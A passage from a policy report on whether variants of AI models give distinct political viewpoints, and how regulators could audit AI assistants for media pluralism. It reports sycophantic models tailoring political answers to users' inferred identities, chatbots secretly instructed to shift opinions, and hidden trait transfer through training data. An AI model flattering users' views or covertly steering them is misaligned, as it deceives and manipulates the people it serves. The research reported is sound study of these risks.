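| Economics variants of GPT-4.1 | Changed | Changed | Changed | Examples only | No test |

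The last column matters because people argue with assistants. A variant might oppose rent caps in its first reply and return to the original model's position after the user objects three times.

### What a prompt can do

Prompts can also greatly shift a model's political answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) prompted seven downloadable models with 200,000 invented character descriptions, then gave them the Political Compass Test. The larger models shifted further and became more polarised. However, the test only allows fixed answers, and Majer and colleagues' work on book reviews suggests that a wide range of characters need not produce a wide range of perspectives.

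Graham and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by putting five of the economics answers into GPT-4.1's system prompt. On economics, the prompt reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, it usually moved the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning but less far, and for the right-leaning version it reproduced little of the shift. An assistant that differs from others only in its system prompt may therefore sound distinctive only on the subjects its owner thought about.

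There is also evidence that one model already contains both sides of an argument. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a single direction in a model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text of each kind, this direction ranks them correctly 94.5% of the time. When Tam strengthened or removed the partisan component as the model wrote, the model changed its tone, reversed some of its stances and invented authorities. Since Tam didn't retrain the model, the opposing positions must have come from what it had already learned. Some political fine-tuning may similarly make one of the model's existing positions the default.

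### What variants keep from the original

If variants mostly draw on what the original learned, they should make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice exam questions that two models both got wrong, because good models will agree on right answers anyway. Among 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer to these questions 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture, or basic design, added about 8. Models can share an architecture without sharing trained weights, so this is only indirect evidence about variants. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

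Shared errors can reveal that models sold under different brands are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. This overlap would justify a regulator asking the companies whether the models share a base, though it doesn't prove that they do. It also wouldn't settle whether the two models express the same political views, because it was measured on exam questions, which have right answers, unlike questions about rent policy.

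A variant can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers first showed this: they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. The first experiments suggested that the effect required teacher and student to start from the same model.

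Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they don't, although the effect is much stronger if they do. Tang et al. counted the students that chose the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group. The last column gives the typical gain in that probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
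|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the transferred trait was a favourite animal, not a political position. But companies often use a model to write training examples for a variant of that same model, and this is when transfer is strongest. Even if a company removed every political statement from those examples, it could not be sure that it had removed the original model's leanings.

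Shared training might also limit how varied each variant's answers are. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 ordinary examples, including 30 metaphors that avoided the subjects they would test. When asked for metaphors about time, the model most often used a river, although none of these examples did. The researchers then added one example for each subject. If the example used the model's most common image, that image rose to 48–92% of answers, but if it used the sixth most common, that image reached only 1–12%. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and they had to repeat it five to seven times before the model learned it.

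If fine-tuning affects political arguments as it does metaphors, light fine-tuning will strengthen a familiar argument against rent caps more easily than it will introduce an unfamiliar one. A company with thousands of training examples could still introduce an unfamiliar argument.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, put more weight on post-training. They compared versions of one base model, Olmo 3 7B, on 15 tasks and measured how much each version's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. A version first trained on the reasoning of two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage. On a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, it lost 78%. Further training on examples from more sources then restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Versions that skipped training on examples and went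 straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

The two studies are compatible. The base model largely determines which answers are most common, and post-training determines how often a variant gives other answers. A company can therefore make its variant's answers more varied than those of other variants by choosing its training examples well, but the variety will still come mostly from what the base model learned in training.

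Parikh's one-word answers show both influences in commercial models. Two versions of DeepSeek V3, released with different later training on the same base, had different favourite answers in 40 of 96 categories. But related models also shared specific rare answers more often than their general habits would predict. Persona-tuned and community-made models were much less conventional than the big American assistants. Judged by other models' answers, theirs were about half as likely on average. Much of that difference disappeared when Parikh had the models always choose their most probable word. WizardLM-2, for example, went from one of the least conventional models to the most conventional. A community model may therefore give unusual answers occasionally, even if its default answer is the common one.

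### R1 1776

Perplexity made R1 1776 in early 2025 by retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors restrict. According to *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. The researchers tested both models on 10,030 questions that R1 censored but other companies' models would answer. R1 replied to 97% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and refused to answer the rest. R1 1776 did neither on any of the questions.

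This difference in open answers concerns viewpoint as well as refusal. But when the researchers got the original R1 past its restrictions, it often gave more information than it had before. On 600 of the questions, GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate than R1 1776's in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. No humans checked these judgments, so the gap in accuracy is less certain than the removal of censorship.

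Compression also partly undid the change. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a smaller R1 1776 model, one of them compressed to save memory. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics that the full copy answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version to customers, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A regulator should therefore test the product that people use, even if the company has published good test results for the model behind it.

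None of this shows that R1 1776 would differ from R1 on rents. *Relative Bias* (2025) asked 100 questions on sensitive issues in American politics and found no significant difference between R1 and the other models tested. A copy of R1 on Amazon's servers was nearly indistinguishable from the original, so a new host doesn't by itself produce a different viewpoint. R1 and R1 1776 are the easiest of the three deployed cases to test properly, because the weights of both are public and researchers could compare them on domestic politics with everything else held constant.

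### Grok's instructions

Grok shows how quickly an owner can try to change a model's viewpoint, and how hard it is to tell what caused a change. In tests from December 2023 and January 2024, it scored left of centre like its rivals, although its owner, Elon Musk, opposed what he called the "woke mind virus" (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*).

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The developer, xAI, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change in Grok's instructions and started publishing its system prompts. In July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them.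 Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI withdrew the instruction. xAI blamed the episode on a change to Grok's instructions and code, not on the underlying model.

For "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image" (2025), the *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. So an owner who rewrites an assistant's instructions may get the intended shift on some subjects and the opposite on others.

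xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, that same week, so people who noticed a change in the public product could not tell whether the instructions or the model had caused it. The conservative positions that Bruinsma and colleagues found in Grok 4.3 raise the same question. To answer it, a researcher would give one fixed version of Grok the same questions many times, with and without each published prompt. If the positions disappeared with the prompt, any company that rented Grok could remove them in an afternoon. If they remained, they would be part of the model, and every product built on it would probably start with them.

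### Truth Social's search assistant

In August 2025 Trump Media, the owner of Truth Social, began testing an assistant called Truth Search AI, which runs on Perplexity's technology. Axios found that it drew mainly on conservative outlets, most often Fox News, while Perplexity's own product cited a wider range of outlets. Perplexity said that its customers could choose which sources to include.

Reporters found that the assistant still contradicted the president, rejecting his claim that the 2020 election had been stolen and describing tariffs as a cost to Americans. Restricting retrieval had apparently changed the list of outlets but not these conclusions. The model's weights may explain this, since neither Trump Media nor its filter had changed what the model learned. The sources may also explain it, because Fox News also reported that Joe Biden won the election.

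Reporters chose questions on which Trump's statements conflict with strong evidence, where an assistant is least likely to change its answer. On rent caps, where respectable sources disagree, a conservative list of sources might have changed the answer much more. Perplexity's own product is also an imperfect comparison, because it may have used a different model and different instructions. A fair test would switch the source filter on and off in the same system and repeat each question enough times to separate the filter's effect from chance.

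### When a variant would count as a separate voice

On current evidence, variants of one model can differ in viewpoint, sometimes by more than models from separate developers now do, but they don't differ automatically. The evidence is strongest for retraining with a consistent slant, because it changed open-ended answers on subjects outside the training. System prompts can also change stances, though less evenly. Restricting retrieval clearly changes which outlets an assistant cites, but its effect on conclusions is uncertain. Whatever the method, a variant is likely to keep many of the original's errors and gaps in knowledge.

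The experiments are also better evidence of what companies could do than of what they have done. Rozado, Agiza and Graham all built variants to be politically different, whereas most businesses adapt a model to handle bookings or write in a house style. Nobody has measured how much ordinary commercial variants of the same base model differ in their political answers.

The missing experiment would start with several base models and fine-tune the same set of variants from each, some on conservative, socialist or green material and others on politically neutral text of the same length. The researchers would repeat every training run, since two runs on the same material can produce different models. They would also test real products built on the same base models. They would ask open questions about subjects the training material covered and subjects it did not, and continue some conversations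 for ten turns with a user who objects. Coders with different politics, who did not know which model had written an answer, would record its stance, arguments and choice of facts. The analysis could then separate the effects of the base model, the adaptation and chance, and weight each product by the share of political questions it receives.

Requiring a variant to differ from its siblings only as much as one developer's model differs from another's would set the standard too low, because the least similar pair of models in IssueBench amounted to only about 1.01 distinct voices. A better benchmark is the difference between answers written by supporters of rival parties. Suppose one variant supports rent caps in 80% of its answers and opposes them in 20%, while its sibling does the reverse. If both are used equally, the between-model number is 1.21. If one has 95% of the use, the number falls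 to 1.04, and the other variant adds very little to what the public hears.

A regulator could reasonably count a variant as a separate voice if its difference from other variants of the same model reached that human benchmark, clearly exceeded the difference between repeated training runs, and appeared in open-ended answers on subjects outside its training. The difference should also persist when a user objects and after the base model is updated. Even then, the regulator should count the variant under its base model when assessing shared errors and dependence on one supplier.

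## What reaches each user and whether it changes opinions

A voter who uses only one assistant hears only one voice, however many a regulator counts in the market. An assistant that adapts to its users can further narrow what each of them hears. Suppose half of a country's voters want a rent cap, half oppose one, and an assistant agrees with whoever asks. Across the country, the effective number of viewpoints in its answers is 2, the maximum for two viewpoints, but each voter hears only the view they already held.

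### How many assistants people use

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task.

The share of people who compare political answers is probably even lower than the 43%. Someone who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about the news uses two assistants but gets only one assistant's account of rent policy. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes people who choose one model for logical reasoning and another for creative work.

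There is less evidence on how often people switch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, found that 82.4% had used at least two assistants in six months, and takes this as a sign that switching is easy. About 31% of Claude's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's, but the Claude figure represents only 14 people. Trying a rival is also easier than leaving an assistant that holds months of conversations, preferences and uploaded files, which Zou argues make switching harder.

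Some people did not choose their assistant. In Zou's survey, individuals bought only 28% of the paid Copilot plans, and employers or schools provided the rest. Someone who has Copilot open all day at work may well ask it about an election too.

### Whether people open the sources

Users could find out what an answer left out by following its links. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The gap is mostly due to the small share of respondents in those markets who use chatbots for news, which is only 9%. This suggests that nearly half of those users (4 out of 9) often click through, though both figures are rounded and self-reports are unreliable. Chatbot users were also more likely than the others to say they clicked to verify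 the news or learn about the source.

Browsing records show much less clicking from AI summaries in search. "Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears ..." (Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb, Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google tends to show summaries for questions that have short answers, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. But people clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits, so for nearly everyone the summary's wording mattered more than its list of sources.

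### Different answers for different users

Language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). Human raters often prefer agreeable answers, so post-training can reinforce this tendency. Assistants can also personalise answers with details from earlier conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT: facts that users ask it to save, and information it draws from past chats. OpenAI's help pages do not explain how ChatGPT selects the second kind.

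In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions and varied only what the asker said about themselves. The table shows how often a model's answers to the 500 most partisan questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

| Asker's stated identity | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
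|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models had less room to move left than right, which explains some of the asymmetry. They also seem to have made assumptions about the anonymous asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked for a description of this person, the models usually suggested a researcher or pollster, and 75% of the time they predicted that the person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Tests with a blank account may therefore measure how a model answers a presumed academic.

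Timoneda's scripted small talk is more realistic than having users announce their party, which people rarely do before asking a question. On a scale from 0 (abortion always illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, 4.8 for strongly conservative ones and 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing. Claude always refused to take a position with users who had revealed nothing but sometimes took one with strong conservatives, so a test from a blank account would have missed those positions. Grok adapted even on a question with an established answer. Its agreement with climate science scored 9.6 out of 10 for a user who had revealed nothing but 6.8 for a strong sceptic.

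A model can also infer an opinion that the user never expressed. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on invented news events, and AI judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Describing the user's political group moved every model towards that group's usual views. The models that responded most to group labels tended to respond least to stated opinions, so testing only one of these cues would miss much of the problem. Judges found that 30% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one when given a group label, compared with 38% when given a stated opinion and 18% when given neither. Users may therefore find a slant based on their identity harder to notice than one based on their stated opinions. But the prompt explicitly asked for an opinion, so everyday answers may shift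 less.

Stored memory can also change which sources an assistant cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials in which six OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions about the American midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, and only a short memory about the user varied. A memory that the user liked a particular outlet made that outlet 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three citations. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted those citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect.

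Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. When given this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's models never cited one. Hagar used an open-source test system, so these figures measure how models respond to such memories but not how often consumer products store them.

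### Whether chatbots change political opinions

Concern about opinion power rests on the assumption that people who hear an owner's views may adopt them. Prat's index is based on the worst case, in which they believe everything they hear. Experiments with chatbots give a better idea of the likely effect, but the results depend on whether the chatbot is trying to persuade and how the conversation starts.

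Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied deliberate persuasion. They recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

In "Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues" (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voting preferences. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

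*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared deliberate persuasion with ordinary slant. Its 1,523 American participants discussed policy proposals for three minutes each with models that leaned left or right on the subject. Some models had instructions to argue their side, while others answered as they normally would.

Researchers had paid all these participants to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it, mostly on subjects the voters chose. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single,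 openly persuasive conversation.

| Experiment | What the chatbot did | Change towards its side |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued a set position | About 9–12 points out of 100 for the leading models |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Argued one side on instruction | 10.6 percentage points more than with natural answers |
| Same | Answered naturally | No detectable change (−0.2 points) |
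| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Same | Argued covertly for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |

In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some of the effect of deliberate persuasion lasts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on Lin's experiment, puts the share that lasted in that experiment at about a third. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation can also affect behaviour, making people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. In Hackenburg and colleagues'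 experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. Supplying more facts had a larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The covert campaign had little effect partly because users rarely heard the argument. Universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, far below that of one open conversation, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so an owner who tried this could lose customers.

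Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly available conversations, which were not a representative sample of AI use. Most of this content was practical requests, such as for information or help with a document. Velez and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, which found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

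Velez's covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise its subject, but the London voter who asks about rents has already done so. Another part of the same study gave participants an incentive to discuss social media, and some of them used a chatbot with hidden instructions to present it favourably. Those participants' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A developer that secretly instructed its assistant to oppose rent caps could therefore influence people who asked about them, though probably less than the openly persuasive experiments suggest.

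On this evidence, regulators should worry more about deliberate steering than about the lean in an assistant's natural answers. The experiment on natural answers ruled out effects as large as the minimum it had defined in advance as meaningful, but it tested only short conversations and measured only whether people supported a proposal. Years of use might have a small cumulative effect. An assistant that never mentions limits on rent increases during a tenancy could also keep voters from considering them, without changing anyone's support for a full cap.

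### Remedies that depend on the user

A choice screen asks people to pick a product instead of accepting the default. Evidence from search engines suggests that it would change little by itself. In "Sources of Market Power in Web Search" (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues required American desktop users of Google to choose a search engine, and Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Paying people to try Bing for two weeks had more effect, and 33% of them then preferred to keep it. A free trial of a rival assistant might therefore do more than a choice screen. But it would widen the range of views people see only if the rival differed from their usual assistant, and the leading assistants now differ little on most domestic issues.

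Portable memory would let people take their stored context to another assistant. People can already do a basic version of this. Velez and colleagues asked participants who used AI to have their usual assistant write a "handoff document" about their preferences, which they then gave to a new chatbot. But easier switching may not lead people to use several assistants. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest barriers to switching and were also the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants.

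Moving saved memories to a new assistant could also reproduce the old assistant's slant. In Hagar's experiment, a stated preference for an outlet affected models from both companies, so a voter who transferred that preference could keep seeing the same newspaper after switching. A transfer tool should let users review and exclude political details and preferred sources separately from work files.

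A setting for sources or viewpoint would make personalisation visible. French telecoms regulator Arcep's *Generative AI* (2026) recommends settings that preserve users' choice of sources and services. Hagar's results suggest that assistants would respond strongly to such a setting. Like the prominence settings in the European Media Freedom Act, though, it could narrow what some people see. An option to show "the best case against my view" would be more likely to broaden it, but would appeal mostly to people who already want to hear the other side. The default matters more for everyone else. Assistants could avoid using a person's inferred party loyalty to shape answers to political questions unless that person asks them to.

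Prompts to compare sources require the least effort, but a general warning about bias can backfire. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested such warnings on people talking to a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, but by only 0.86 points with the strongest one. The warning made accurate corrections less persuasive.

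A more specific prompt might avoid this. After answering a question about rents, an assistant could link to a tenants' group and a landlords' association and state what they disagree about. The browsing data suggest that few people would open either link, so the answer itself should include a sentence on each side's main argument.

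## Monitoring and disclosure duties

A regulator has to collect assistants' answers to find out whether they give both sides' arguments on rents. Europe's main instruments for monitoring pluralism cover laws, companies and audiences instead.

### What regulators measure now

The most developed of these instruments is the *Media Pluralism Monitor* from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF). Experts in 31 countries gather evidence on about 200 variables. CMPF combines these into 20 indicators in four areas and gives each area a risk score. The table shows the 2026 scores from CMPF's pages *France 2026* and *Denmark 2026*.

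| Area | Main subjects | France | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Protection | Free-expression law, journalists' safety | 40% | 17% |
| Market Plurality | Ownership, concentration, finances | 71% | 62% |
| Political Independence | Political influence over the media | 39% | 24% |
| Social Inclusiveness | Minorities' and local communities' access to media | 34% | 33% |
| **Overall** | Average of the four | **46%** | **34%** |

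CMPF found in 2026 that market concentration posed the highest risk to media pluralism across Europe. Its Media Pluralism Monitor scores concentration among media companies separately from concentration among digital intermediaries, so it can show when a few companies control access to news. It does not cover what those companies' assistants tell voters about issues such as rent. Its results also lag, since the 2025 edition used data from 2024, according to *MPM 2025 results*.

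Ofcom relies more on surveys, which ask people where they get their news. Suppose an assistant answers the London voter's question with findings from a *Guardian* investigation, and the voter doesn't click the link. The *Guardian*'s web statistics show no visit from the voter. In Ofcom's survey, the voter might name ChatGPT, or nothing if the answer didn't feel like news. Neither record shows that the *Guardian* supplied the facts or that the assistant passed over other newspapers. People probably don't click in most cases, given that Google's users clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits.

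### Dragomir's five layers and three tiers

*Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026) proposes adding a second set of data to the existing measures of ownership, funding and audience. The study draws on MJRC's consultancy work for European media regulators and on interviews with 16 regulatory experts. It divides the infrastructure behind AI answers into five layers.

| Layer | What it affects | Evidence a regulator could use |
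|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which outlets and languages the model learned from | Licensing deals, blocked crawlers, published summaries |
| Models | How many products depend on one developer | Partnership announcements, company disclosures |
| Compute | Who can afford to build and run assistants | Cloud agreements, company filings |
| Interfaces | Which assistants people use and which sources they show | Surveys, test questions |
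| Alignment | What an assistant emphasises, tones down or refuses to say | Repeated test questions, published policies |

"Alignment" here covers post-training, system prompts and similar controls. Dragomir treats training data, interfaces and alignment as the layers that directly affect pluralism, while models and compute set the conditions under which the others operate. The study then sorts the evidence by how easily a regulator can obtain it:

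- **Tier 1, observable now:** the assistants people use, the sources they cite, which publishers have licences or block crawlers, and the effect on publishers' traffic.
- **Tier 2, partly observable:** ownership, partnerships, dependence on particular models and cloud providers, and public bodies' purchases of AI.
- **Tier 3, mostly hidden:** complete training datasets, internal alignment work and confidential contracts.

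Evidence about a single layer can fall into several tiers. For example, a regulator cannot inspect everything a model learned from, but it can check whether a local newspaper blocks the developer's crawler. Tier 2 includes changes that an ownership register would miss, such as the April 2026 revision of Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership. The revision allowed OpenAI to offer its products through any cloud provider, while Microsoft kept a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

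Dragomir advises starting with Tier 1 and seeking powers to obtain the rest later. This is sensible because citations and blocked crawlers already show a good deal about whose reporting reaches the public. But the study has not tried the whole framework. Its plans for seven countries identify who could collect the data, but it has not collected any. Its audit procedure also records the types of sources in an answer in more detail than the arguments. An assistant could cite a ministry, an opposition party and a newspaper and still reach the same conclusion about rents as every other assistant, so a regulator would also need to test viewpoints.

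### An audit of one country

Dragomir considers the Netherlands a promising place for a pilot, partly because it has strong research capacity and language is already a visible issue in its media. The Dutch media regulator would first need a list of the country's outlets, including local and minority-language ones. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Mapping Information Pluralism on AI Systems* starts each country study with such a list. Without one, an audit can show which outlets assistants cite but not which ones are missing.

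The questions would cover the nine subjects Dragomir suggests, which range from elections and the courts to cultural policy and minority communities. With ten questions on each subject, the regulator would have 90. It could ask six assistants each question in five wordings, ten times per wording, and collect 27,000 answers in Dutch. Asking 30 of them in Frisian too would add 9,000 answers. Four rounds a year would produce 144,000.

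An audit's precision depends more on the number of questions than on the total number of answers. Suppose one assistant cites the public broadcaster NOS in 40% of its 4,500 Dutch answers. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. But answers to the same question tend to cite the same outlets. In the worst case, each question provides only one independent observation, and the margin is about 10 points. MJRC's Hungarian audit used only 20 questions, each in about 8,000 wordings, so its results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions each quarter makes changes easier to detect, because differences between questions largely cancel out.

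Software can extract the links, but people have to check a sample of the answers. Dragomir's coders would record whether an assistant answered, whether its links worked, what types of sources it used, whether local and public service media appeared, and whether the answer contained errors or misleading omissions. They would look for patterns, such as an assistant consistently citing the government on disputed policies but rarely citing independent media.

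The Hungarian audit shows how coding choices can affect the results. MJRC counted all the EU's websites as one source, which ranked first. If it had counted the Commission, the Parliament and the agencies separately, Reuters might have ranked first. MJRC also separated citations from judgements about outlets, which included 779 recommendations, 304 cautions and 103 links to disinformation. A count of mentions would have treated a warning about a newspaper as visibility for it. The coded sample of 400 answers had only one answer for each combination of question, assistant and language, so it could not show how much an assistant's sources vary when the same question is repeated.

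A confidential annual survey of publishers would provide information that test questions cannot. Dragomir would ask whether each outlet has an AI licence, blocks crawlers, gets visits from assistants or has found its work wrongly attributed. The regulator should report the results by size, region and language, because licences could cover most of the national audience and still exclude most outlets. The European Commission has already sent publishers a narrower questionnaire about Google's opt-out from AI search, with answers due on 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*).

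The table gives a rough budget for the Dutch audit. All the prices are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting answers | 144,000 at 5 cents each | €7,200 |
| Checking 5% of them | Two coders, ten minutes each per answer, €50 an hour | €120,000 |
| Running the system | One engineer | €100,000 |
| Publisher survey and reports | Fixed sum | €50,000 |
| **Total** | | **€277,200** |

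That is about 2% of the public funding for GPT-NL, the Dutch language model. Checking all the answers by hand would cost €2.4 million, so the budget depends on how far the regulator can trust its software to check them instead.

The regulator could publish its method, its coding rules and the results for each assistant, but keep some of the questions secret. It would not need to disclose any publisher's contract.

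### Powers to obtain company data

Anyone can ask a public assistant questions without a special law, as MJRC has done in several countries. But companies' terms of use may forbid automated collection, so a regulator would be safer with an explicit right to test. It would need further powers to see how many people ask political questions, what answers they receive and which documents the model was given.

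The EU's Digital Services Act offers the strongest route. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive this status (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI reports 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

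Article 34 of the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess the risks its service poses to media pluralism, among other things, and Article 35 will require it to reduce the risks it finds. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request internal data to study such risks, and other qualifying researchers can use data publicly accessible on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

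A Dutch university could use the same power to request total counts of political questions and of the outlets cited in the answers, without seeing private conversations. Those totals would supply the weights that outside measures of exposure diversity now lack. But *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference keynote that Article 40, though helpful, is not a perfect solution.

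The duties also may not cover all of ChatGPT. The Commission classified it as a search engine, but it often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled. If it doesn't count, an answer about rents that comes entirely from the model's training could fall outside the duties. These rules don't apply to assistants with fewer than 45 million EU users, even one that is popular in a single small country.

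The European Media Freedom Act, whose main provisions have applied since August 2025, deals with pluralism more directly but gives less access to data. Article 26 requires the Commission to arrange independent monitoring of the EU media market at least once a year, including concentration, the effects of online platforms, and risks to pluralism and editorial independence. The Media Pluralism Monitor is an obvious basis for this work, and *The EMFA and safeguards to media pluralism* (Albanesi, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) uses it to map Europe's laws on the subject. But Article 26 does not entitle the Commission's researchers to an AI company's logs. Dragomir suggests that the European Board for Media Services, which brings national regulators together, coordinate audits across countries. These would show, for example, whether an assistant licenses newspapers in Germany but none in Latvia.

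The AI Act opens a small part of Tier 3. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Under the Commission's template, large developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. A Dutch regulator might find a national newspaper on the list, but a local paper could be missing because the developer never collected it or it was too small to make the top 10%. The summary also does not show which pages the assistant retrieves when it answers.

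### Labels on AI news answers

Users could receive some of this information directly. IPPR, the think tank behind the British citation audit, proposed in January 2026 that AI news answers carry standardised "nutrition labels" showing the kinds of sources used, such as peer-reviewed studies and articles from professional news organisations.

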